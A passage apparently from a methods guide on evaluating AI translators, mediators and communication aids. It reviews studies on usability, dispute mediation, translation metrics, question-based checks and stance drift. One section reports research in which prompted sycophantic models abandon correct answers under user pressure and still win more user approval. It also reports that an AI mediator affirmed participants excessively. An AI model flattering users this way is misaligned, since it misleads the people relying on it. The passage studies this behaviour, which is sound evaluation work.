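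A comparison group that receives messages without substantive content can also be useful. Mohammed and colleagues included this condition in a version of the strategy game Diplomacy played by AI agents. The agents exchanged meaningful messages in some games, exchanged random noise in others, and could not communicate in the rest. The agents achieved better collective results with meaningful messages than with noise or silence. In a study with people, the equivalent might be a dispute mediator that sends polite encouragement at regular intervals but never refers to the dispute.

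It has become harder to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, notes that a control group with ordinary internet access may encounter AI through search engines and AI-written web pages. Participants may also use commercial chatbots at home. Researchers can block certain websites, but this makes the control group's experience less like normal life, which now includes AI search results. They have to decide whether to compare the mediator with normal life or with no AI, and record what the control group actually used.

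*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, since an update halfway through the trial would mix results from two systems. It also recommends randomising whole teams if participants might share the tool with colleagues, and cautions that a single trial supports conclusions about only one model, one task and one population.

### Ouvia: asking the sender twice

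Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, studied whether speech translation is usable for an English speaker who needs something from a Portuguese speaker. Each exchange had four phases:

1. A sender read aloud an English request of about 40 to 60 words, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist. One of four translation systems, chosen at random, turned the recording into Portuguese text.
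2. A receiver whose first language was Portuguese read the translation and answered up to ten open questions about it. The questions covered details that would matter in practice, such as doses, dates and allergies.
3. A validator who knew both languages marked each answer right or wrong and gave the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.
4. The sender rated their satisfaction with the translation, their trust that it conveyed the message, and their willingness to use it in real life. The average of these three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, was the usability score.

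Senders completed the last phase twice. The first time, they had only their own words and a Portuguese translation they could not read, so their ratings mostly reflected their expectations of the technology. They then learned how the receiver had answered and what the validator thought, and rated the translation again. The first rating allowed Attanasio and colleagues to separate senders' optimism about translation software from their response to how it had performed.

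The study produced 1,738 judgments from 174 speakers in three groups. An exchange counts as usable here if its second rating was at least 4.

| Senders | First rating | Second rating | Fall | Exchanges rated usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 0.19 | 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 0.20 | 49% |
| Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 0.40 | 43% |

Ratings fell in every group once senders had some evidence about the result. They fell twice as far among Hindi speakers, probably because the systems translated their speech less well. Among men, the validators' adjusted scores averaged 76.4 for white Americans and 62.7 for Hindi speakers. The choice of translation system mattered most. After adjusting for the system, the topic and the first rating, Attanasio and colleagues found no significant overall difference in usability between the language groups, although white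 American women still gave higher ratings than Hindi-speaking women.

The share of questions the receiver answered correctly was the best predictor of usability. Its correlation with the second rating was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the validator's overall score and 0.42 to 0.49 for the automatic quality metrics. Its advantage was greatest among the best translations, where the other measures barely predicted which ones senders would find usable.

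Some of this advantage may come from the design, because senders gave their second rating just after seeing the receiver's results. That can't fully explain it, since senders had also seen the validator's overall score, which predicted their ratings less well. But they had not seen the automatic metrics, so the comparison with those is less fair.

Ouvia also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these senders would have done better with a phrasebook or by speaking English slowly to a Portuguese pharmacist. Nobody had to hand over medicine based on a translation, and receivers could not ask the sender to explain. The senders read prepared text in a quiet place, which probably made the systems perform better than they would in a busy pharmacy.

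About a fifth of the senders dropped out before the last phase, which was on average six days after the first. Replacements who had not made the recordings supplied 380 of the judgments. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the original senders, which suggests that using replacements did not distort the data, but also slightly weakens the idea that the ratings capture what a particular speaker needed.

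Attanasio and colleagues treat usability as the outcome and use the receiver's answers to predict it. For many purposes, an evaluator should instead treat those answers as the outcome, because whether a pharmacist understood the dose matters more than whether the customer would use the app again. Ouvia already collects the data needed to measure understanding.

### Hale and Gratch: a staged dispute

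Disputes need a different approach because no validator can mark a settlement right or wrong. Hale and Gratch judged settlements by the participants' own priorities. They recruited 164 people online to play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the wrong jersey arrived, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The two can negotiate over the refund, the reviews and apologies, or walk away.

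GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute. In 55 disputes an AI mediator built on GPT-5 models could step in after any message, in 50 a human mediator could do so, and 59 had no mediator. The researchers used four main measures:

- Impasse is the share of disputes in which somebody walked away.
- Points show how much each side got of what it wanted.
- Joint points are the two sides' points added together.
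- Emotion is the positive or negative feeling in the seller's messages just before and just after the mediator stepped in, as labelled by another language model.

Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the issues before the dispute. A side's score was the sum of *w* × *l* over all the issues, where *w* was the number of points it gave the issue and *l* ran from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Both sides scored zero if either walked away. The buyer's priorities were always the same: 57 points for a refund, 16 for removing the seller's review, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review and 13 for an apology.

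Suppose a seller gives 60 points to removing the buyer's review, 20 to avoiding a refund, and 10 each to keeping the seller's own review and receiving an apology. If the seller pays a full refund, both reviews come down and nobody apologises, the buyer scores 73 (57 for the refund and 16 for the removal of the seller's review) and the seller scores 60, for a joint total of 133. If they agree on a partial refund and leave both reviews up, the buyer scores 42.5 and the seller 20, for a joint total of 62.5. The first deal is better for both because each gives up something the other values more.

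Such trades are possible only when the two sides want different things. Hale and Gratch measured this difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. It is about 0.44 for the seller in the example. It would be close to zero for a seller who gave 70 points to avoiding a refund and 10 to each of the other issues, since both sides would then mainly want the same money.

| Measure | Result | Significance |
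|---|---|---|
| Impasse | 47.3% with AI, 54.2% with no mediator, 58.0% with a human | p = .53 |
| Seller's points | AI's advantage over human mediators grew with the room for trades | p = .04 |
| Buyer's points | Same direction | p = .16 |
| Joint points | Same direction | p = .056 |
| Negative emotion | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with AI, no significant fall in the other groups | p = .01 for the difference between groups |
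| Positive emotion | Rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with AI, no significant rise in the other groups | p = .11 for the difference between groups |

Mediation may still affect whether people settle, because the study was too small to reliably detect a difference in impasse of the size it observed. It had fewer than 60 disputes in each group. If the true difference between an AI mediator and no mediator were the seven points observed here, a study would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

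The positive results are also fragile. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < .005 for new causal claims, and none of the differences between groups in the table meets it. The labelling model's ratings of anger agreed moderately well with human ratings, with a correlation of .58, but its ratings of sadness and fear hardly agreed with them, and both emotions also count towards the negative emotion score.

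The analysis of points left out the disputes with no mediator and compared the AI only with human mediators, so it is unclear whether the AI helped people reach better deals or the human mediators hindered them. The human mediators were crowdworkers with a short page of instructions. They suggested a trade-off at 7% of their opportunities, while the AI did so at 38%. When they made suggestions, they typically told both sides that they would have to compromise, whereas the AI proposed specific packages of refunds, returns and revised reviews, as a trained mediator might well do too.

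The AI buyer made the disputes more uniform and ensured that there was some anger to mediate. But the joint points then combine a person's result with a language model's. GPT-4o may also accept a sensible package from a mediator more readily than an angry customer would. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's private priorities, which real disputants often hide. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people or to comparisons with professional mediators.

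### Why approval is weak evidence of success

Asking people whether they liked the system is easier than measuring how it affected them. However, while users can easily judge whether a system was pleasant and agreed with them, they often can't judge whether it was right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personalities. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. They told two sycophantic versions to agree with and validate the user, one mildly and one strongly, and gave the fourth version no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for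 the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three contested policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants also trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one.

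A separate group of 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, such as complaints about noisy neighbours. An AI judge scored the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. However, emails improved by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so the study could have missed a difference that was large relative to that improvement.

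An evaluator who ranked these four versions by satisfaction would have put the one that best resisted false claims in last place. This does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on a benchmark and approval in discussions of opinion, where there was no correct answer. Their instructions also changed both the model's warmth and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the objective version's manner.

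The roommate experiment suggests that users' approval can hide differences between mediators, even when the people and the task are the same. Participants' trust in the AI and in the professional mediators grew by similar amounts, but 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Participants' average rating of how important each issue was to them rose by 0.20 points after talking with the AI and fell by 0.36 after talking with the professionals. Somebody who leaves the preparation more attached to every issue has less room to compromise when the roommates meet. With 38 participants, this is only tentative evidence, but it led the researchers to rewrite the AI's instructions, which cut its affirming messages to 16.8%.

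Evaluators can still ask users what they think. They can make the answers more informative by asking again after users have learned what happened, as Ouvia does, and by checking the answers against something users did.

### When satisfaction, agency and identity are the outcome

There is a good case for treating users' approval as more than a poor substitute for accuracy. People care about being treated with respect, choosing their own words and sounding like themselves, and a system that takes these away harms them even if it conveys every message accurately.

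The objection is strongest for people who rely on a device to speak. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) discusses augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices, which people with communication disabilities use to compose messages, sometimes with only their eyes or a single switch. Speech often exceeds 150 words per minute, while text-based AAC can be as slow as two words per minute. Language models could narrow the gap by suggesting whole sentences.

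An AAC user might want to tease a friend but accept the device's polite sentence on the same subject because correcting it would take several minutes. If the friend understands and replies, the exchange went well as measured by speed, grammar or the friend's comprehension, but the user did not get to make the joke. Frisch and colleagues warn that a high text entry rate can hide a loss of authentic voice or autonomy.

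Only the user can judge whether an AI-assisted message expresses what they meant. Frisch and colleagues therefore suggest that users review logs of their own conversations and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were and how much control they kept. They also suggest asking users whether a synthetic voice feels like an extension of themselves, and having them keep diaries over a longer period. A study should also measure effort separately, such as by counting switch presses, because a faster device may still be exhausting.

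They want these measures to be used alongside practical ones, and they also propose tasks that test whether the user conveyed a specific idea or got somebody to do something. Neither the proposed AI features nor the evaluation methods built around them have been tried with AAC users yet.

Evaluators can measure satisfaction and agency and still heed the evidence against relying on approval. A user's satisfaction is direct evidence of how the user feels, but not of whether a pharmacist understood the dose. Identity is harder to measure because it depends partly on other people. The writers in the political opinion study often felt that the AI had expressed their views better than they had, but readers came away with an exaggerated idea of those views. Frisch and colleagues also suggest asking the user's conversation partners, and evaluators should do so for this reason.

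Evaluators should also report these outcomes separately. If they average speed, accuracy and sense of control into one score, a large gain in speed can hide a loss of control that the user would not have accepted. How much each outcome matters depends on the person and the occasion. An AAC user may want exact words with a doctor but be happy with a quick approximation with a friend. Evaluators should therefore ask users about their priorities in each situation before measuring how well the device served them.

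## Measuring whether the message arrives intact

A single quality score may not show what a message has lost by the time it reaches the receiver. A translated appointment reminder can give the right date in a tone that offends the patient, and a summary can turn mild support for a plan into enthusiasm. To find these failures, evaluators can write a checklist for the situation, ask questions that the receiver should be able to answer, or compare the position the sender took with the one that came across. Researchers have automated each method by using language models in some of the human roles. This reduces the human work needed, but it doesn't establish whether a real receiver would have understood the message.

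### How translation metrics work

Developers of translation systems mostly rely on automatic metrics. Older ones such as BLEU and chrF count the words or strings of characters that a translation shares with a reference translation, usually written by a person. These metrics can give a good translation a low score because it uses different words from the reference.

COMET is a neural network that predicts the rating a human would give a translation. Its developers trained it on many human ratings, and it takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation as input. CometKiwi predicts ratings without a reference, so developers can use it on text that nobody has translated before.

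Other metrics are modeled on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. GEMBA-MQM and MQM-APE use a language model to mark the errors.

These metrics are useful for telling bad translations from decent ones. But evaluators normally apply them to isolated sentences, with no information about who is speaking to whom. A metric used this way can't show whether a sentence is too stiff for a friend or too familiar for a judge.

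### A checklist written for the situation

Haznitrama and Oh designed their checklists to cover what the metrics leave out. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a line of dialogue with a description of the scene. It identifies what the speaker is trying to do, how the two people are related, and how a translation between these two languages might go wrong. It then writes the criteria, wording each one so that "yes" means success. After the system under test translates the line, the same model judges the translation against each criterion.

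The criteria fall into three layers. The first is meaning, which includes whether the translation keeps names and quantities. The second is conversational function, which includes whether a request still works as a request. The third is social fit, which includes politeness, honorifics and whether the wording would embarrass the listener.

The score for scenario *s* is

*p*ₛ = criteria met ÷ total criteria

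and a system's pass rate is the plain average of *p*ₛ over all 5,624 scenarios. A scenario with 7 criteria therefore counts as much as one with 34.

The average checklist has about 3 criteria for meaning, 6 for function and 7 for social fit. Haznitrama and Oh chose this balance because existing metrics already largely cover meaning. A translation could therefore fail every criterion for meaning, meet all the others and still score about 81% (13 out of 16). A serious mistake in meaning would probably cause other failures too, but an evaluator who adapts this method for a clinic should report meaning separately, or fail any translation that gets a dose wrong, regardless of its other scores.

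Haznitrama and Oh tested ten interpreter setups: seven language models and three dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 89.8%, while the small model Tiny Aya scored 44.1%. All ten did best on meaning, worse on function and worst on social fit. The table gives average pass rates across the ten setups, using Haznitrama and Oh's groupings of similar criteria.

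| Layer | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 69.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Conversational function | 56.8% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Social fit | 51.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 55.6% |

The true decline may be smaller than the one in the table. The three dedicated systems received only the sentence and the names of the two languages, so they had no information about how formal to be. The AI judge was also stricter than native speakers in most languages, mainly on function and social fit. Still, the language models had a description of the scene, and their scores fell in the same order.

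A system's score also depends heavily on its instructions. Haznitrama and Oh tested seven models on about 1,090 difficult scenarios, using four different briefs. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate literally and gave it no context, it met 40.3% of the criteria. Adding a description of the scene raised this to 44.9%, a brief like the one a professional translator receives raised it to 64.1%, and a fuller brief with notes on the two languages and cultures raised it to 75.2%.

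Some of this gain follows from the design. The literal brief instructed the model not to adapt its tone, and the checklist then penalised it for not adapting. The model that wrote the checklists also had the cultural notes, so the same notes gave an interpreter a rough guide to what the checklist would reward. The experiment shows that a developer can get much better scores from the same model by changing its brief, but not how much of the improvement a Korean listener would notice.

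### Where the checklist and the metrics disagree

The line to Zhiya about not being able to change the past shows why the two approaches can give opposite results. CometKiwi rated the translation highly, but the checklist failed it. Google Translate's Korean version is accurate and grammatical. But a Korean speaker has to choose a level of formality in almost every sentence, usually through the verb ending, and Google Translate used *-seumnida*, which suits a news bulletin or a business meeting better than an attempt to console somebody. It had received only the sentence, without the context needed to select the right ending.

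The checklist score of 2 out of 23, or about 9%, probably makes this failure look worse than it was. One stiff verb ending can make a translation fail separate criteria for warmth, closeness, tone and politeness, so the same fault may count many times. A Korean listener would still have learned that the past can't be changed, and might have blamed the app for the coldness. The score is better evidence that the translation was flawed than of how much of the message was lost.

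To see how often such disagreements occur, Haznitrama and Oh ranked all the translations from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system, on each of four metrics. The fourth, RATE, is a recent metric for translations that depart from the literal wording.

| Share of translations | CometKiwi | GEMBA-MQM | MQM-APE | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the metric's top quarter, met at most 60% of criteria | 10.7% | 11.7% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
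| In the metric's bottom quarter, met at least 90% of criteria | 62.0% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 62.2% |

Roughly one in nine of the translations that a metric rated most highly did badly on the checklist. In one, a Korean speaker told a friend, "I'm sorry, but I don't believe in such things." The Arabic translation was formal, as if the two were strangers, and used the masculine form of "sorry" although the speaker was a woman. In another, a superior's sarcastic question to a subordinate came out in polite Korean and read as sincere. CometKiwi ranked both translations in its top quarter, and GEMBA-MQM and MQM-APE flagged no errors in either. The second mistake could easily change what the subordinate does next, because someone who misses the sarcasm may simply answer the question.

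The last row of the table is weaker evidence against the metrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro met about 90% of the criteria on average, so most of its translations would do well on the checklist however a metric ranked them. Among translations by either of the two strongest systems, the metrics' scores had almost no correlation with the checklist scores, which is stronger evidence. When Haznitrama and Oh pooled all ten systems, the correlations rose to between 0.30 and 0.53, largely because the metrics scored strong systems higher than weak ones.

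A developer can therefore use a metric to discard poor systems but needs something else to find the messages that a good system gets wrong. It is less certain that this checklist is the right replacement. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced these translations, wrote the criteria and judged the results. Checks found no sign that it favoured its own work, but a model might also omit criteria for the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Having a professional interpreter add criteria to a sample of checklists would help reveal such gaps.

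### Questions that the message should answer

Doctors sometimes check that patients have understood by asking them to repeat the instructions in their own words, a technique called teach-back. An evaluator can similarly ask the receiver specific questions, as Ouvia did with Portuguese readers. Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues (2021) automated the process in *Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions*. They generated questions from a reference translation and compared the answers with those from the machine translation.

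Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed a version that needs neither a reference nor a receiver. They had in mind an English speaker who wants to send somebody health information in a language the sender can't read. AskQE works as follows:

1. GPT-4o breaks the English sentence into single facts, and a second model discards any that the sentence does not support.
2. Llama 3 70B uses the sentence and the remaining facts to write questions, about three per sentence.
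3. Llama answers the questions using the original sentence.
4. Google Translate produces a backtranslation, which is a translation of the translation back into the source language. Llama answers the same questions using this text.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages their similarity.

One measure of similarity, called F1, is twice the number of words the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. It is 1 when the answers contain the same words and 0 when they have none in common.

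Ki and colleagues give the example "or if you have high blood pressure". Llama generated one question from it, in garbled English, about what the person might have. The answer from the original was "high blood pressure". The Spanish translation contained a deliberate error, *muy alta*, so the answer from the backtranslation was "very high blood pressure". The answers share three words and contain seven in total, so F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ 7, or 0.86.

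The first row of the table below is this example. The other two rows are invented to show how the same question would work with worse errors.

| Translation, put back into English | Answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| or if you have *very high* blood pressure | very high blood pressure | 0.86 |
| or if you have *low* blood pressure | low blood pressure | 0.67 |
| or *unless* you have high blood pressure | high blood pressure | 1.00 |

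The questions miss the last error. If the sentence came from a list of reasons to call a doctor, "unless" would tell people with high blood pressure not to call. But the only question is about what the person has, and that answer hasn't changed. A second question, such as "Should somebody with high blood pressure call?", would have caught the mistake. This method can only find errors in the parts of a message that the questions cover.

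The score of 0.86 for "very high" would not stand out either, because harmless misspellings averaged 0.84 in tests on deliberately damaged translations of COVID-19 information. Ki and colleagues classify changes of intensity as minor errors, which is reasonable for much ordinary text. In a clinic, such a change could matter, since a patient with moderately high blood pressure might decide that the warning applied only to more serious cases.

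Some errors classified as critical are nearly as hard to detect. The average F1 was 0.81 when the translation added new information that changed the meaning, 0.75 when it left something out, and 0.48 when it replaced a word with its opposite or changed whether the sentence was negative. Additions are probably hard to detect because Llama writes its questions from the original sentence. If a translation adds "and muscle pain" to a list of symptoms, only a question about the whole list will reveal it. An evaluator could look for additions by also writing questions from the backtranslation and answering them from the original.

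The backtranslation can hide errors too. Google Translate may turn a wrong Spanish word back into the right English one, so the sender sees no problem. Ki and colleagues had GPT-4 check for this and found that between 10% and 13% of the critical errors, depending on the type, were no longer identifiable after backtranslation, so asking questions about the English text could not reveal them.

Ki and colleagues also tested AskQE on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked real errors. AskQE's average F1 score fell from 0.74 for translations with the mildest problems to 0.69 for those with critical errors, a small difference for a user to act on. They then simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation according to its score. Decisions based on AskQE's F1 score matched the professionals' judgement 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best of the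 other metrics.

That result is less impressive than it looks. Ki and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that rejected a translation only when about five or more answers differed. Llama wrote an average of 3.4 questions per passage, so this rule must have accepted nearly everything, yet it was right 74.2% of the time. So most of the translations were probably acceptable, and a user who trusted all of them would have done almost as well as one who followed AskQE. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when most messages are fine, and the share of dangerous translations that a method catches would be more informative.

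The questions seem more useful when people can read them. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish whether each of 20 translations was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids. A table of AskQE's questions and answers improved their decisions more than highlighted errors or a language model's written assessment did. Participants also rated the table the most helpful and least tiring aid.

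One likely reason is that the table shows details that an average leaves out. A reader who sees "high blood pressure" next to "very high blood pressure" can decide whether the difference matters. But participants were still better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones.

### Comparing the position sent with the position received

A message can keep all its facts and still misrepresent how strongly somebody feels. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured this with 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". They gave a language model a proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument of up to 100 words. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose which of the five positions the text expressed. They repeated both steps 100 times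 for each combination of proposition and position.

For each proposition, the results form a table with a row for each of the five positions sent and a column for each of the five positions received. If every message arrived intact, the diagonal would contain only ones. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal values across all propositions. A model that chose positions at random would score 0.2.

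None of the nine models tested in their default setup scored above 0.7. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593, and its results for each position show where the losses came from:

| Position sent | Received exactly | Right side, wrong strength | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | 29.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
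| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The stance preservation rate is the average of the first column of figures, (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593. Strong positions almost always survived, while "agree" and "disagree" usually became stronger, which Liu and colleagues call polarisation. They call a change to the opposite side flipping, and it happened to 7.6% of the "agree" messages. The errors in the neutral row are a third pattern, deviation from neutrality, in which a balanced text seems to take a side. GPT-5.4 rarely made the reverse errors of softening a strong position or turning a position neutral.

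The average gives each of the five positions equal weight, but real opinions are seldom spread evenly. Suppose 30% of senders agree, 30% disagree, 20% are neutral, 10% strongly agree and 10% strongly disagree. GPT-5.4's rate would then be only 0.42, because most senders would hold the moderate positions that it preserves worst. An evaluator who knows what a system's users tend to think can adjust the weights to match.

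The measure also counts "agree" read as "agree strongly" as a total failure, just like "agree" read as "disagree strongly". This is too strict for many purposes. If any position on the correct side counts as a success, GPT-5.4's success rate rises from 0.59 to 0.92.

The choice between the strict and lenient measures can change which model looks best. Llama 4 Maverick beats GPT-5.4 on the strict measure, scoring 0.673, because it is much better at preserving moderate positions. It falls behind on the lenient measure, scoring 0.85, partly because it reversed 34% of the messages that disagreed strongly. Reversals matter more to a council that wants to know whether residents support a new road. In a negotiation, the strength of a position may matter more, since somebody who mildly prefers a term will often trade it away.

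The larger problem is that the main test has no human sender or reader. Liu and colleagues examined this in a small side study of one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned". Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments and chose the position each expressed, and the researchers took the most common choice as the human reading.

The results suggest that some of the measured drift would not affect human readers. When GPT-5.4 wrote arguments that disagreed with the proposition, people read all 20 as "disagree", as intended, but GPT-5.4 classified all 20 as "disagree strongly". The "agree" arguments would have failed with human readers too, because the model had written the wrong argument. All 20 opposed abandoning AI, including one that began "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." A sender who checked them would probably have noticed the error.

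One proposition can't show how common each kind of failure is, and one about abandoning AI may be an unusual case for an AI model. The study suggests that a perfect score is unrealistic. Individual readers chose the same position as the group only 74.3% of the time, so people also disagree about where "agree" ends and "agree strongly" begins. A fairer standard would be how well people recover positions from arguments that other people wrote, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

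The political writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues, which used real writers and thousands of real readers, provides better evidence that AI exaggerates opinions. AI versions also made writers seem more extreme in this experiment, but only by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The two results are compatible because a small shift is enough to move a message from one of five categories to the next. But the smaller figure gives a better idea of what readers notice.

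The drift also depends on how the model is set up. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and gave it more time to reason, its preservation rate rose to 0.775, and it preserved "agree" 72.2% of the time. But it preserved neutral positions less often than before, a decline that a developer who tracked only the average would have missed.

### Which method suits which mediator

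For an interpreter, the choice between questions and a checklist depends on what people use the translation for. Carpuat and colleagues distinguish between getting the gist of a foreign text, publishing a translation, and holding a conversation. Somebody who wants the gist needs the main facts, so a few questions are enough. In a conversation, tone affects how the other person responds, and a checklist is better at detecting problems with tone. A hospital needs both, so it could have nurses write questions about doses and dates, and have interpreters write criteria for how to address an elderly patient or deliver bad news.

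Questions are also a natural way to test summarisers. An evaluator should write some from the original document, to find what the summary left out, and some from the summary, to find what it made up. Because a summary of a long report has to omit something, the evaluator should decide in advance which omissions are acceptable.

A rewriter that softens or polishes messages is more likely to change how strongly somebody seems to feel. To measure this, the evaluator can ask the writer to rate their own position and a reader to estimate it from the rewritten message. A 100-point scale is better than five categories because it shows the size of the shift. One factual question, such as "What does the writer want you to do, and by when?", would also show whether a polite email had lost its request.

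AskQE treats the original message as correct, so it must be adapted to evaluate advisers, whose advice may be wrong. The evaluator could ask the driver with the parking ticket which deadline applies and whether there are grounds for appeal, and compare the answers with a lawyer's.

Evaluating a dispute mediator requires comparing positions, but "agree" and "disagree" are too crude for a quarrel with several issues. In the jersey dispute, Hale and Gratch had sellers divide 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them. An evaluator could have two roommates do the same and then ask each to guess the other's division, before and after mediation. If the guesses become more accurate, the mediator has helped the roommates understand each other, even if they don't settle.

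Some mediators are supposed to change the message. A roommate may want the mediator to pass on a complaint about the dishes but leave out the insults, and a measure that rewards exact preservation would score this as a failure. The evaluator therefore has to ask senders beforehand which parts the mediator must keep and which it may soften or drop, and score only the parts it must keep.

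## Finding misunderstandings and failed repair in conversations

Checklists and questions can show that one message went wrong, but in a conversation people may correct the error, or it may spread as later turns build on it. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to compare what each person meant with what the other understood, turn by turn. The transcript alone may not reveal this, since a conversation can read smoothly even when two people have completely misunderstood each other.

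### How to code a transcript

A coder can work through each conversation in four steps:

1. For every turn, write down what the speaker meant and what the listener understood.
2. Mark the first turn where the two differ in a way that matters.
3. Classify the cause.
4. Record whether anyone noticed the difference, whether anyone tried to repair it, and whether the repair worked.

The first and hardest step is identifying where a misunderstanding occurred. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) shows how to do this with recordings in which one person describes a route to another, whose map has slightly different landmarks. Each landmark has its own identifier, so the coding scheme can record separately which one the speaker meant and which one the listener had in mind. Full misunderstandings were rare, but pairs had difficulty where one map showed more copies of a landmark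 than the other. Abbaschian treats these findings as only suggestive because a language model labelled the data.

Most conversations come with no independent record of what people meant, and a coder who guesses will tend to find whatever seems plausible. Abbaschian therefore requires observable evidence, such as a later correction, a later action, or the person's own account. The surest method is to interview the two people separately, soon after the conversation, and go through it with each of them turn by turn.

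For the second step, Abbaschian counts a difference as a misunderstanding if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker wanted. This excludes disagreements, in which the listener understands the message but rejects it, and ambiguous remarks that nobody misread.

The fourth step needs a definition of a repair attempt. Sato (2026) gives one in *Repair as Representational Work*, a study of people building software with AI. The attempt must follow an output that the person recognises as wrong, aim to fix it, be something other than the opening request, and have a recorded result. In two of eighteen cases, Sato also found that a useful correction reached someone who could not act on it. A coder should therefore check that the person understood the correction before marking the repair as successful.

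### A conversation at the pharmacy

Suppose a father from Spain goes to a British pharmacy and talks to the pharmacist through an interpreting app. He says that his son is *constipado*. In Spain this means that the boy has a cold, but in parts of Latin America it can mean that he is constipated, and the app chooses that sense. The coding sheet for this invented exchange might look like this:

| Turn | What the speaker meant | What the listener understood |
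|---|---|---|
| 1, father | The boy has a cold and needs something for it | The boy is constipated and needs something for it |
| 2, pharmacist | How long has he been constipated? | How long has he had the cold? |
| 3, father | He has had the cold for three days and isn't eating much | He has been constipated for three days and isn't eating much |
| 4, pharmacist | Dissolve one sachet of this laxative in water every evening | Dissolve one sachet of this cold remedy in water every evening |
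| 5, father | Is this for the cold? | Is this for the constipation? |
| 6, pharmacist | Yes, it is for constipation | Yes, it is for colds |

The two columns differ in every row, yet each reply fits the turn before it. The pharmacist asks only how long the boy has been "like this", which suits either complaint, and remedies for both come in sachets. The coder should mark the first turn as the start of the misunderstanding. The errors in the other five turns follow from it, so counting them as new misunderstandings would record one bad translation as six.

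Nobody noticed the misunderstanding, so it counts as undetected. In the fifth turn, the father makes a sensible routine check. This resembles a repair but does not meet Sato's definition, because he has not noticed anything wrong. The check fails because he repeats the same word and the app mistranslates it again. Abbaschian points out that a repair is sent the same way as the original message, so it can fail in the same ways.

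If the father had recognised the word "laxative" on the box and asked about it, the coder would record a detected misunderstanding. It would count as resolved if he left with a cold remedy, and as unresolved if he gave up and went home. A backtranslation of the first turn might also have alerted the father if it had used *estreñido*, the unambiguous Spanish word for constipated. A coder who read only the English side of the conversation would probably miss the misunderstanding, because it would look like an ordinary sale.

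### Eleven mechanisms

An evaluator can start from Abbaschian's scheme to classify the causes of misunderstandings. The scheme draws on nine fields, including linguistics, social psychology and communication engineering. Of its eleven mechanisms, eight usually generate a misunderstanding, two usually amplify it, and one governs whether people detect and repair it.

| Role | Mechanism | What goes wrong |
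|---|---|---|
| Generates | Intent underspecification | The speaker has not yet settled what they want |
| Generates | Common-ground overestimation | Somebody wrongly assumes that the other person has the same background knowledge |
| Generates | Perspective-taking failure | Somebody knows that the other person's view differs but doesn't allow for it |
| Generates | Encoding ambiguity | The words have two readings and the listener picks the wrong one |
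| Generates | Referential misalignment | The two people connect the same expression to different things |
| Generates | Presupposition mismatch | A phrase takes for granted something the listener does not accept |
| Generates | Pragmatic inference failure | The listener misses what the speaker implied |
| Generates | Illocutionary force mismatch | The listener mistakes one kind of act for another, such as a refusal for a request |
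| Amplifies | Channel and medium distortion | The medium drops, delays or alters something |
| Amplifies | Attributional distortion | Somebody blames a communication problem on the other person's character |
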